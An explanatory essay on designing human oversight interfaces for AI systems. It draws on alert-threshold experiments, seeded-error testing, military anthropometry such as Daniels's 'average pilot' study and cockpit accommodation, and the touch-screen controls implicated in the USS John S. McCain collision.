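# Individualised and standardised design of human oversight interfaces for AI systems

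## What an oversight interface is, and the ways to fit it to people

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues define human oversight of an AI system as supervision by at least one person, who usually has the authority to change what the system does or undo its effects. A radiologist who checks an AI tool's readings of head scans provides oversight, as does a university officer who reviews an automated ranking of applicants. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. The operator is the person who watches the system and corrects, overrides or stops it. The oversight interface is the set of displays, alerts, review tools and controls the operator uses.

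Operators differ in body, skill, attention, experience and readiness to trust a machine. A standardised design gives all of them the same layout, limits and behaviour. An individualised design varies between operators and is either adjustable, meaning the operator changes the settings, or adaptive, meaning the system changes them using data about the operator. A standardised design may suit few of the people who use it, while an individualised design may be based on a wrong guess about the operator.

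### What an operator does

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which the operator monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. In its hospital example, an AI tool marks suspect regions on a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding. The radiologist notices a false reading, judges it a danger to the patient, decides to override it and changes the report.

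The interface affects this loop through what it shows, when it alerts the operator, and how it lets the operator intervene. A display can hide the relevant sign, show it late or scatter it over several screens. An alert helps when a sign is present but easy to overlook. The controls determine whether the operator can intervene in the time available and without too much effort. Weakness in one part can cancel the benefit of another. For example, a well-timed warning does little good if the harm occurs before the operator can complete the override.

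*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) distinguishes synchronous oversight, in which people watch operations in real time, from asynchronous oversight and from anticipatory oversight, in which they set the limits of permissible action before the system runs or between runs. Many organisations would also count a person who must approve every output and does so as a matter of routine. By the paper's account, that person provides no oversight, so a log full of approvals is poor evidence that anybody was checking.

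### Four conditions, and how far an interface reaches

Sterz and colleagues hold that an operator is effective only if four conditions are met. Causal power means that the operator can make a real difference to the system or its effects. The operator of a factory robot may need a stop button, while a reviewer using a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the fault. Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. Self-control is the ability to choose that action and carry it through. A severely sleep-deprived operator lacks it, and so does one who watches a fleet of driverless vehicles where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. Fitting intentions means that the operator wants to reduce the risk. A racist reviewer who overrides the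 high rankings of applicants of colour is ineffective despite meeting the other three conditions.

An interface most directly affects causal power and epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list factors that help or hinder oversight, and every technical feature in their table supports one or both of these: ways to intervene, explanations of the system, readable inputs and outputs, and a preselection of the outputs worth reviewing. One feature, which they call adaptability, supports both, as when an operator slows the system's output or calls up additional information. For self-control and fitting intentions, the table lists training, motivation, exhaustion and job design, but no technical features.

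That division is probably too sharp, because layout can shape what operators take their job to be, and through that their motivation. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve experienced graders 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each. Most began regrading every answer by hand, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One participant attributed this to the page, where the answers were formatted like an exam and prompted old habits. When the groups then designed their own interfaces on paper, two groups deliberately left out the accept-or-reject decision for each test. The evidence that layout affects motivation is thin (twelve people's reports and some paper sketches, with no count of errors caught), but the mechanism is plausible. An interface can also reduce dullness by sending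 the operator a varied and manageable set of cases, which changes the job itself, but no interface can correct ill intent.

### One alert threshold, five ways to set it

Suppose a checking tool estimates, for each output of an AI system, how likely it is that the output is wrong, and alerts the operator when the estimate passes a threshold. A low threshold catches more errors and raises more false alarms. A high one does the reverse. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, gives the best setting for a tool that decides alone. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, use this rule, here in slightly simpler notation:

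β = ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

Here p is the share of outputs that are wrong, F is how much worse a false alarm is than correct silence, and M is how much worse a miss is than a catch. The tool should alert when the evidence is at least β times as likely when the output is wrong as when it is right. If 5% of outputs are wrong and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, β is 19 × 1/10, or 1.9, so the tool should alert when the chance of an error is above about 9%.

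The best threshold for an alerting tool is the one that leaves the fewest errors after a person has reacted to the alerts, and people react differently. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) gives the example of a smoke alarm set to detect the faintest smoke. People learn to ignore it, and more fires may go unnoticed than with a less sensitive alarm.

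Their experiment tested this with 47 people and a simulated spell-checker. Each participant edited four passages, one easy and one difficult at each of two thresholds. The more specific threshold raised fewer false alarms than the sensitive one but missed more errors in the text, and the tool made the same total number of mistakes under both. On easy passages, the stronger editors left about 30% fewer errors with the sensitive threshold, while the weaker editors did better with the specific one. On difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive threshold, and the choice of threshold made little difference for the stronger editors.

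The statistical evidence is mixed. The claim that the better threshold depends on ability passed the usual 5% significance test in one of eight analyses, and the 30% figure comes from the more able half of the group on the easier texts. The claim that the threshold depends on ability and text difficulty together passed in three of four analyses and narrowly missed in the fourth.

Ergonomics, the study of fitting equipment to people, has a standard set of design choices. *Use Of Anthropometric Data*, a teaching outline on body measurements, lists designing for extreme individuals, for an adjustable range and for the average. Software can also adjust itself, and an organisation can keep the same equipment and change who uses it.

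Building for the average means choosing the threshold that works best across all operators. In the spell-checker experiment, that would be the sensitive threshold, which left 6.79 errors per easy passage, compared with 7.47 for the other threshold, and 11.6 per difficult passage, compared with 12.0. The weaker editors would then have the setting that was worse for them on every easy text. For body measurements, *Engineering Anthropometry* rejects this approach outright, and the US Air Force found that none of the pilots it measured was average on every measurement.

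A designer can instead build for a design range, the span of human differences that a single design is meant to accommodate. *How to Use Anthropometric Data* gives the 5th to the 95th percentile of the population as a standard range. For the alert, this would mean testing thresholds on weak and strong operators and keeping one at which everyone in the range achieves an acceptable catch rate. Designing for a range is easy when needs differ in only one direction, as with a doorway, which admits everyone if it is high enough for the tallest person. A threshold is harder to set because it can give one operator too few alerts and another too many false alarms, and there may be no single value that works acceptably for both.

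Many tools already let the operator adjust the threshold. Gadala and colleagues mention a breast-cancer detection tool with nine combinations of settings, and note that some alerting tools reach the market with adjustable thresholds but no guidance on choosing them. In their experiment, 35 participants had a preferred threshold, but it was not significantly more likely to be the one that worked better for them. Participants who were better at spelling were no better at choosing a threshold.

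Botzer and colleagues had students set the alert threshold in a simulated quality-control task. Every group missed the optimal setting, but students came closest when they saw the probability of a fault both when there was an alert and when there was none. In an earlier study by Lehto and colleagues, participants moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time, yet performed nearly as well as people whose threshold the system set optimally. Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, write that the correct setting is hard to work out, partly because people react so strongly to false alarms, and that the information needed for it is hard to collect. People may also not make an adjustment if it is difficult or has to happen often (*How to Use Anthropometric Data*).

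If the system adjusts the threshold, the operator does not have to. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) proposes using reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the rewards that follow its actions, to decide when an alert is worth interrupting a particular user. Such a system needs a rule for matching the setting to the person, and common sense does not supply one. Gadala and colleagues give the example of a collision warning for drivers. Novices may need a more sensitive warning because they overlook dangers, or a less sensitive one because they brake hard at false alarms. Earlier research supports both effects, and only a trial of that particular warning with the drivers who will use it can show which is larger.

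The remaining option is to keep the threshold fixed and select or train people to work with it. Airports do this with X-ray screeners. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that insert pre-recorded images of weapons and bombs into scans of real bags, both to keep screeners alert and to identify those who detect too little. The equivalent in AI oversight is the seeded error, a known mistake placed among real outputs to test whether the operator catches it. It directly measures overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output or action when it is wrong. Seeded items have to look genuine, though, and Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that visible artefacts in the inserted images could make the method less effective.

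Published advice tends to recommend several of these options at once. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) lists personalisation and adaptive automation among the technical supports for operators, and training among the human factors. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve articles, recommends adaptive and adaptable designs, alerts standardised across manufacturers, and matching tasks to operators' expertise. It gives no rule for choosing between these when they conflict.

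### When a personal setting beats a common one

Part of such a rule follows from elementary statistics. Between-person variance is how much operators differ from one another on a measure, averaged over occasions. Within-person variance is how much one operator's results vary from occasion to occasion. When between-person variance is large relative to within-person variance, a few observations of each operator are enough to show what each one needs. When it is relatively small, the differences seen in a few observations are mostly due to chance.

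Suppose each operator has a true value on some measure, such as the share of errors they catch, and these values have variance T around a known group mean. Suppose also that this value determines the operator's best setting, and that the harm from a wrong setting grows with the square of the error in estimating it. A designer who gives everyone the common setting is in effect guessing the group mean for each operator, and the expected squared error of that guess is T, by the definition of variance.

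A designer who sets the interface personally uses the operator's own average over n observations. If one observation has within-person variance S, and the observations are independent, their average has an expected squared error of S/n. The personal setting is better when S/n is smaller than T, that is, when

n > S / T

If operators catch 80% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people, T is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. Each seeded error is scored 1 if caught and 0 if missed, so the score of an operator with catch rate c has variance c(1 − c). S is the average of this variance over all operators, which is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.15. The ratio S/T is 15, so the personal setting is more accurate only after more than 15 seeded errors per operator. With five, the typical error of the personal estimate is about 17 percentage points, compared with 10 for assuming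 that everyone is average.

The required number depends heavily on how different the operators are. With the average catch rate still at 80%:

| Standard deviation between operators | T | S | Seeded errors needed per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 0.1575 | more than 63 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 0.15 | more than 15 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 0.12 | more than 3 |

A dedicated test can reach such numbers. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* reports one in which 124 professional screeners each examined 128 images, 64 of which contained a prohibited item. In the 10-point example, 64 seeded errors would reduce the typical error of a personal estimate to just under 5 points. Seeded errors accumulate slowly during ordinary work. If one output in 50 is a seeded error, an operator must review 800 outputs to see 16.

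A weighted mix of the two estimates, with weight n/(n + S/T) on the personal average and the rest on the group mean, has a smaller expected error than either alone. With 15 seeded errors, the weights are equal and the typical error is about 7 points, compared with 10 for each estimate by itself.

The arithmetic also helps explain why operators choose their own thresholds badly. Outside a test with feedback, operators seldom learn which errors they missed, so their own samples may contain many false alarms and almost no misses.

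Two of the assumptions favour personal settings. The first is that the true value stays constant while observations accumulate, but a catch rate measured in an operator's first month may not hold in the sixth. The second is that one number can describe an operator, but in the spell-checker experiment the better threshold changed with the difficulty of the text. If an operator needs separate settings for easy and difficult cases, each setting needs its own run of seeded errors.

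## The US Air Force's search for an average pilot

*The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952) warned engineers against designing for the average body, a common temptation when users differ in size. Gilbert Daniels, a lieutenant at the US Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory in Ohio, used a 1950 survey that recorded 132 measurements of each of more than 4,000 aircrew. He picked ten of the measurements and found that none of 4,063 men were close to average on all ten.

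Daniels chose the ten measurements for their use in making clothes, and he mentions no crashes, though people now usually tell this as a story about crashing planes and badly built cockpits. His arithmetic still applies to any equipment that has to suit people in several ways at once.

### Ten measurements

Daniels needed a definition of "average" that was not too strict, because fewer than 6.4% of the men were within half a centimetre of the mean height. He counted a man as average if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, since he wanted a band that held the middle 25 to 30% of men and was at least as wide as one clothing size. For height, with a mean of 175.5 cm and a standard deviation of 6.2 cm, the band ran from about 174 to 178 cm. Daniels set the limits to whole centimetres, which made most of the bands slightly wider than 0.3 standard deviations. The neck band was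 much wider than that because necks differ by so little, and it held 42% of the men.

He then removed men one measurement at a time. The last column below shows how many would have remained if the measurements were independent, meaning that a man's size on one could not be used to predict his size on the others.

| Measurement | Men in the average band, out of all 4,063 | Men left after this step | Men left if measurements were independent |
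|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 | 0.17 |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

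With independent measurements, the share of men who pass all ten tests is the product of the ten single shares:

0.260 × 0.252 × 0.308 × 0.272 × 0.269 × 0.274 × 0.422 × 0.244 × 0.274 × 0.248 ≈ 0.000003

Out of 4,063 men, that is about 0.01 of a man. Each test is fairly generous, but ten in a row leave almost nobody.

The real numbers fell more slowly because body measurements are correlated. Among all the men, 27% had an average crotch height, roughly the length of the leg. Among the 143 who had passed on height, chest and sleeve length, 51% did, since a man of average height with average arms tends to have legs of about average length. Chest size depends much less on height. Of all the men, 25% had an average chest, compared with 29% of the men of average height. If the ten measurements had been perfectly correlated, several hundred men would have passed every test.

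Even the two men who were average on the first nine measurements were not average in every dimension. Daniels looked at 100 other measurements of one of them and found that 62 were in the middle 40% of the population, 29 were below that range and 9 were above it.

The exact figure of zero depends on where Daniels stopped, since two men would have remained if he had used nine measurements. Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, repeated the exercise on two newer databases, with a band of 0.35 standard deviations. Of 6,068 US military personnel, three were average on all ten measurements. Of 2,391 civilians from North America and Europe, none were, although one person lasted through nine. The three who passed make up 0.049% of the military sample. (The paper converts this into 387 million people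 worldwide, which is a hundred times too many.)

All three were men, and no woman remained after the sixth measurement. Pettys-Baker and colleagues calculated a single average for both sexes in a military sample with about twice as many men as women. An average for a mixed group can therefore be a poor guide to everyone in the smaller subgroup.

### Why percentile ranges leave out so many people

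Daniels advised engineers to design for a range. In his example, heights from 5 feet 5 inches to 6 feet 1 inch cover the middle 90% of the men.

This works for one measurement, but the same multiplication applies to ranges when there are several. A design that fits the middle 90% of people on each measurement fits 81% of people on two independent measurements (0.9 × 0.9), 59% on five and 35% on ten. To fit 90% of people on ten independent measurements, a designer would have to cover about the middle 99% on each.

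Body measurements are correlated, so the share of people a design excludes has to be found from data on real people. Moroney and Smith (1972), in *Empirical Reduction in Potential User Population*, took 13 measurements that matter in a cockpit, such as sitting height, reach and knee height, from a survey of 1,547 naval aviation personnel. They found that 814 people (52.6%) were outside the 5th and 95th percentile limits on at least one measurement, whereas designers commonly assumed that these limits would exclude 10% of users. Limits at the 3rd and 98th percentiles, then the requirement for aircraft cockpits, excluded 32.3% rather than the expected 5%. If the measurements had been independent, the two sets of limits would have excluded about 75% and 49% respectively.

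Correlation between measurements again affected how many people each one excluded. Sitting height excluded 152 people. Seated eye height, which has a correlation of 0.93 with sitting height, excluded only 57 more. Reach, which has a correlation of 0.38 with sitting height, excluded another 110 even though it was applied fourth. Only 11 of the 78 pairs of measurements had a correlation above 0.70.

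Most of the 814 people outside the 5th-to-95th-percentile limits missed them on only one or two measurements (355 on one and 168 on two). Making the right one or two parts of a cockpit adjustable could make it fit many of them.

The 52.6% figure probably overstates how many people would have had trouble flying, because Moroney and Smith excluded anyone outside the limits in either direction, and a pilot with narrow hips fits a seat built for wide ones. Even so, setting percentile limits on separate measurements is a risky way to meet a target for the whole population. The Navy had such a target by 1980, requiring all its aircraft to accommodate 90% of their users, according to Bartholomew's *The Effects of Multiple Anthropometric Constraints on the Accommodation of Personnel* (1980).

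In *Prediction of Anthropometric Accommodation in Aircraft Cockpits*, Zehner (2001) measured how well people fit the cockpit of an aircraft in service, the T-38 jet trainer. Its designers had worked from the 5th to 95th percentile men of the same 1950 survey that Daniels used. Zehner put small and large people in the cockpit, recorded what they could see and reach, and used the results to predict that about 12% of male pilots and between 37% and 50% of female pilots would not fit. The problems mainly affected small pilots, who could not see far enough over the nose or properly reach the rudder pedals or throttle. Zehner was surprised that the figure for men was as low as 12%, because percentile limits on several body dimensions together exclude more people than a limit on one.

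### Designing for combinations of measurements

The percentile method relies on the idea of a "5th percentile person" who is small in every way. Such people are rare. Zehner notes that in a 1967 Air Force survey only 1.3% of subjects were below the 5th percentile for both height and weight, while 9% were below it for one or the other. Predicting the rest of the body from height and weight does not solve the problem, because the prediction is an average. For a man at the 95th percentile on both, the predicted head length is only at the 66th percentile, so a helmet of that length would be too short for many tall, heavy men.

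The Air Force's later method considers combinations of body measurements. Zehner starts with six: sitting height, eye height, shoulder height, arm span, buttock-to-knee length, and knee height. He applies principal component analysis, which replaces correlated measurements with a smaller set of uncorrelated scores. Two scores capture 90% of the variation in the six measurements. One describes overall size, and the other ranges from people with short torsos and long limbs to people with long torsos and short limbs.

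Each person then becomes a point on a chart with these two scores as its axes. Zehner draws an ellipse around 99.5% of the points, picks eight positions on its edge and converts each back into six body measurements. Four of the resulting bodies, in inches, are:

| Body type | Sitting height | Buttock to knee | Arm span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small overall | 30.1 | 20.0 | 56.6 |
| Short torso, long limbs | 32.2 | 24.4 | 68.9 |
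| Long torso, short limbs | 35.8 | 21.0 | 60.8 |
| Large overall | 37.9 | 25.5 | 73.1 |

The designer checks that all eight can work in the cockpit. People inside the ellipse are less extreme and should then fit as well.

Pilots who are small in some dimensions and large in others expose design problems that uniformly small or large pilots do not. A pilot with a short torso and long limbs has legs only an inch or two shorter than the largest pilot's but needs the seat more than five inches higher to see out, which can bring the knees or shins close to the instrument panel. A designer who assumes that small pilots raise the seat and large pilots lower it would miss this case.

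The method's results still depend on who is in the sample. Zehner's pooled sample matched the Air Force's flying population, which was 85% European-American. The longest-limbed test body calculated from it had an arm span of 73.6 inches, compared with 74.7 inches for African-Americans alone. Using two scores also leaves out some variation, such as short arms combined with long legs, but Zehner judged this variation too small to justify more test bodies.

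Variants of the approach have since spread. *Designing Military Cockpits to Support a Broad Range of Personnel Body Sizes* (Lindsey, Ganey and Carroll, 2019) describes a set of body-size cases from a joint Air Force and Navy trainer programme that gives aircraft designers representative dimensions. *Multivariate analysis using anthropometric data and a virtual fit tool*, a best-practice guide, treats such methods as necessary to estimate accurately how many users a design fits.

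### Crashes and adjustable seats

Pettys-Baker and colleagues repeat the popular history, which they take from Todd Rose's book *The End of Average* (2015). In this account, fixed cockpits based on measurements from 1926 led to a wave of accidents, with 17 crashes on the worst day. The Air Force then measured its men to redesign the cockpits. In popular retellings, adjustable cockpits followed and pilots' performance improved dramatically.

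The documents from the time support little of this. Daniels claimed that cockpit measurements would have given much the same result as clothing measurements, but he did not test this. He offered engineers data on ranges and his laboratory's calculations for problems involving several dimensions, but did not recommend adjustable seats. Hertzberg and Daniels gave clothing as the main reason for the 1950 survey, explaining that new aircraft put crews under physical stresses that called for skin-tight garments, and that the existing measurements were no use for making them.

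Adjustable seats also predated the survey. In a 1946 Army Air Forces report that Daniels cites, Randall and colleagues described fighter seats that slid up and down on tubes as common practice, but they were unhappy with the design because the tubes leaned back by about 13.5 degrees. A short pilot who raised his seat by 3.5 inches to see out also moved 0.9 inches backwards, which made the rudder pedals harder to reach.

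Randall and colleagues did record a serious wartime problem with body size, but its cause was different. The pilots and their missions had changed while the design range stayed the same. Manufacturers had designed fighters around a height limit of 5 feet 8 inches. When the military needed many more pilots in 1942, it raised the limit to 5 feet 10 inches without considering whether the aircraft could fit them. Extra fuel tanks then lengthened flights from about three and a half hours to as many as eleven.

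There is some evidence that poor fit contributed to accidents, though it comes from the Navy and from a later period. Lodge (1963), in *Pilot Stature in Relation to Cockpit Size*, examined 680 jet and 424 propeller accidents between 1958 and 1961 to which the pilot had contributed. Navy pilots were on average more than an inch taller than the Air Force men of the 1950 survey, whose measurements had shaped many Navy cockpits. The manufacturer of the A4D attack jet had treated the survey's 95th percentile as the upper size limit for flying it safely, and about 12% of Navy pilots exceeded that limit.

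Lodge compared the heights of the accident pilots with those of 1,190 Navy pilots from a separate survey. Pilots over 72 inches had 37 more jet accidents than expected from their share of the survey group, a statistically significant excess equal to about 5.5% of the total. The heights of the propeller pilots did not differ significantly from those of the survey group.

This suggests, but does not prove, that tight cockpits caused the extra accidents. Lodge had no figures for flying hours, and he compared the accident pilots with Navy pilots in general, so the excess would shrink if tall men were more likely to fly jets. He recognised that the survey might understate the share of tall jet pilots, but answered that the cockpits would then fit even more of them badly. That is a fair point about fit, but it does not address the problem with the accident comparison. He also did not show that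 height mattered more in jets than in propeller aircraft, since the pilots who had accidents in the two types did not differ significantly in height.

Lodge's results also make the story of a transformation after 1952 harder to believe. Lodge describes cockpits designed from the 1950 survey that still fitted many tall pilots badly about a decade later. Neither Daniels nor Lodge compares performance or accident rates before and after a change in cockpits, which would be needed to support the story. Size was also not the only problem, since pilots sometimes confused one control with another.

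He explained that investigators could overlook body size because its influence is very hard to see in a single accident and becomes visible only when someone pools hundreds of records. In 2001 Zehner still wrote that only a few accident investigations had named it as a cause. For the same reason, an AI error that an operator misses may look like a personal lapse until someone compares many such misses across operators.

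### From bodies to minds

The same multiplication applies to mental differences. An oversight interface that suits the middle 90% of operators on each of ten unrelated traits, such as reading speed, memory or trust in the system, would suit only about a third of operators on all ten, or more if the traits are correlated. Moroney and Smith could look up in a table how sitting height relates to reach, but a designer of oversight interfaces is unlikely to have a similar table for attention and trust.

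Mental traits are also harder to measure than physical ones. Heights in Daniels's sample had a standard deviation of 6.2 cm. If repeated measurements of one man's height varied with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the variance within a person would be about 1/38 of the variance between people, and a single measurement would be enough for a personal setting. The earlier catch-rate example required more than 15 seeded errors.

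An adult's sitting height changes little from year to year, but an operator's catch rate can change with practice, fatigue or a new version of the AI system. The military can measure pilots once and, as Lodge recommended, consider their size when assigning them to aircraft. An organisation that matches operators to interfaces by their catch rates would have to keep measuring them.

People are also better at noticing a bad physical fit than a badly suited interface setting. A pilot who cannot reach the pedals usually finds out on sitting down, and can move the seat. The editors in the spell-checker experiment could not reliably tell which alert threshold suited them. Pilots can still miss a bad fit, however. Zehner suggests that small pilots managed in the T-38 by stretching or by flying with a loose harness, or had never met an emergency that required full rudder or throttle at once. An operator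 who has only worked quiet shifts may likewise not know that the override takes too long.

Zehner's test method applies to oversight interfaces better than his measurements do. He started with what every pilot must be able to do, such as see the runway and push the rudder pedal all the way, and then checked whether people with awkward combinations of body dimensions could do it. For an oversight interface, the required tasks might include catching a particular kind of error and completing an override in the time available. The test group should then include operators with uneven strengths, such as an expert who reads quickly but trusts the system too much, and a careful novice who stops for every false alarm.

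## The USS John S. McCain collision and the argument for one control layout

Pilots can pull the wrong lever even in a cockpit that fits their bodies. In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, of the Air Force laboratory where Daniels later worked, analysed 460 errors in operating aircraft controls. They collected accounts of the errors through interviews and written reports, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). About half of the errors came from confusing one control with another, and only about 3% came from being unable to reach a control.

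These are shares of reported errors, so they do not measure how dangerous each kind was. In a companion study of instrument reading, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), Fitts and Jones asked people to describe an error in detail, which brings out mistakes that people noticed, survived and remembered. The figure for reach was probably also low because height limits had kept many of the worst-fitting men out of the cockpit. Even so, trained pilots often confused their controls, which a better seat would not have prevented.

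### Levers in a different order

Part of the confusion came from differences between aircraft. Three levers stood side by side in the cockpit: the throttle for engine power, a lever for propeller speed and one for the mixture of fuel and air. Their order depended on the aircraft:

| Aircraft | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-25 bomber | Throttle | Propeller | Mixture |
| C-47 transport | Propeller | Throttle | Mixture |
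| C-82 transport | Mixture | Throttle | Propeller |

A pilot who had learned on the B-25 reached left for the throttle. In a C-47 the same movement changed the propeller setting, and in a C-82 it changed the fuel mixture.

One remedy is to put the levers in the same order in every aircraft, which is easier in a new design than in aircraft already flying. According to UX Magazine's *Pilot Error, Chapanis and the Shape of Things to Come*, manufacturing constraints kept the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis from moving easily confused controls further apart, so he introduced shape coding. This gives each control a knob that the hand can recognise. The landing-gear lever got a small wheel and the flap lever a wedge. Conventional aircraft still have controls that pilots can tell apart by touch.

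Fixed positions and shaped knobs are standardised designs. They help novice and veteran pilots without anyone having to measure either, provided that a wheel-shaped knob controls the landing gear in every cockpit. Control errors also occur outside aircraft. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) adapted the original questions to driving and computer use, and found that the control errors in the two were very similar.

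### The controls on the McCain's bridge

Seventy years after Fitts and Jones's research, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain had touch-screen throttle controls, with no knobs that sailors could feel. On 21 August 2017 the ship turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten of the destroyer's sailors and injured 48, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

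Sailors could steer the ship from five stations, three of which mattered in the accident, as Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau explains in *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018). The helm normally controlled both the rudder and the propellers. In difficult waters, the lee helm, also on the bridge, could control the propellers while the helm still controlled the rudder. Aft steering was an auxiliary station for emergencies.

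The steering mode determined how control moved between stations. In computer-assisted manual mode, people at both stations had to act to transfer control. In backup manual mode, which bypassed the steering computer, any station could take control without permission or acknowledgement from the station that had it.

The ship's written guidance made computer-assisted mode the normal one, but its commander chose backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard for everyone on the bridge. Soule writes in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a summary of the official reports, that the commander thought backup manual gave a more direct connection to the steering, and that captains of other ships had told him they preferred it too.

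The ship had two propeller shafts, each with its own throttle on the screen. The throttles were normally "ganged", or linked, so that moving one moved both. The crew could transfer them to another station one at a time, and some actions unlinked them automatically.

### From the transfer to the collision

Shortly before 05:20, the commander saw the helmsman struggling to hold course while adjusting speed. He ordered the lee helm to take over control of the propellers. The crew had not discussed this change beforehand, and the ship was already moving among other vessels at about 20 knots. The helmsman was holding some right rudder to counter the current.

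The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate of the watch both told investigators that they were transferring thrust. One of them also transferred the steering, though Soule says it is unclear which. Professional Mariner puts the steering transfer at 05:20:39, when the steering mode also changed. The port throttle had moved to the lee helm while the starboard throttle was still at the helm.

The helmsman's wheel now had no effect, and at about 05:21 he reported a loss of steering. The steering equipment was still working, but the lee helm had control of the rudder and nobody there was giving the right-rudder orders needed to keep the ship on course. The ship began turning left towards the tanker.

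The first step in the emergency procedure was to press a button that would have returned control to the helm. The helmsman did not press it because he thought it would send control to aft steering. The officer of the deck, who was responsible for the ship's safety and navigation, told him to skip that step because she believed the ship was still in backup manual mode. The NTSB concluded that pressing the button would probably have prevented the collision.

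The commander then ordered the ship to slow down. The throttles were no longer linked, and the lee helmsman reduced only the port one. Singapore's investigators recorded the port shaft at 66 revolutions per minute and the starboard shaft at 90. The stronger push on the right-hand side turned the ship further left, and the rate of turn roughly doubled:

| Time | Course | Turn to the left, degrees per second | Events |
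|---|---|---|---|
| 05:21 | 228° | 0.26 | Helmsman reports loss of steering |
| 05:22 | 216° | 0.2 | Crew signals that the ship is not under command |
| Soon after 05:22 | 204° | 0.4 | Commander orders 10 knots, and only the port shaft slows |
| 05:23 | 194° | 0.5 | Aft steering has control |
| About 05:23:25 | 183° | 0.54 | Helm has taken control back |
| About 05:23:45 | 177° | Turn nearly stopped | Aft steering has control again and the crew applies right rudder |

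Control of the rudder went from the lee helm to aft steering, then to the helm and back to aft steering. After taking control the second time, the crew there tested the rudder by turning it 33 degrees to the left, which delayed the turn away from the tanker. Right rudder followed and had almost stopped the destroyer's swing to the left when the tanker struck its left side at 05:23:58.

### Design, training and fatigue

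The NTSB found that the touch-screen system made the operators' errors more likely, one of 27 conclusions reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*. It also called the separate transfer of thrust for each shaft "unnecessarily complex", according to Task & Purpose. The screen gave the lee helmsman nothing to feel when the throttle settings no longer matched. A pair of levers would have let him feel the mismatch and let anyone looking at them see it.

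The NTSB found that the crew had not learned to perform the basic functions of the watch, including transferring steering and thrust. Sailors had to complete a list of tasks to qualify for a bridge station, but the McCain's version did not require them to demonstrate a transfer. The commander signed the boatswain's mate's qualification on the day he arrived, before he had used the bridge equipment at sea. Even the senior officer responsible for training standards on that equipment did not understand the transfer procedure.

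The ship's operating procedures did not explain how to shift steering between bridge stations, and the technical manual did not explain how to link the throttles or what the "ganged" indicator meant. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*, which describes how journalists later rebuilt the two stations as a 3D model, also reports that the Navy's manual did not fully explain how to split steering and thrust between two stations in backup mode.

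The NTSB found that the watchstanders, particularly the lee helmsman, were acutely fatigued, which impaired their awareness of the situation and their response to the emergency. The 14 people on the bridge had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24. The Navy had no programme to ensure that crews were rested before a watch.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB put the Navy's poor oversight first, because it had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It named backup manual mode as a contributing factor but did not mention the touch screens, so Riviera's headline, *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*, overstates the finding. The US Navy's earlier *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017) puts more of the blame on its sailors, citing mainly complacency, over-confidence and a failure to follow procedures,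 with poor knowledge of the control console as a major contributing factor.

A single accident cannot show how much each factor mattered. Better-trained sailors might have corrected the transfer within seconds, and a clearer console might have protected the tired, badly trained crew on watch. The second possibility matters more to a designer, who cannot count on every operator being rested and well trained.

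### The return to physical throttles

In August 2019 the Navy announced that, starting in summer 2020, it would install physical throttles on all destroyers of the McCain's class that had the touch-screen system. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's ship programmes, said the system had become "overly complex". USNI News reports in *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) that physical throttles were probably the most common request in fleet surveys.

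A survey measures what sailors like, which may differ from what they operate best, as with the alert thresholds in the spell-checker experiment. The sailors' preference is more credible because the NTSB favoured levers for a separate reason, the immediate feedback they give by touch. A firmer test would compare errors on the two kinds of control among tired crews and sailors new to the ship.

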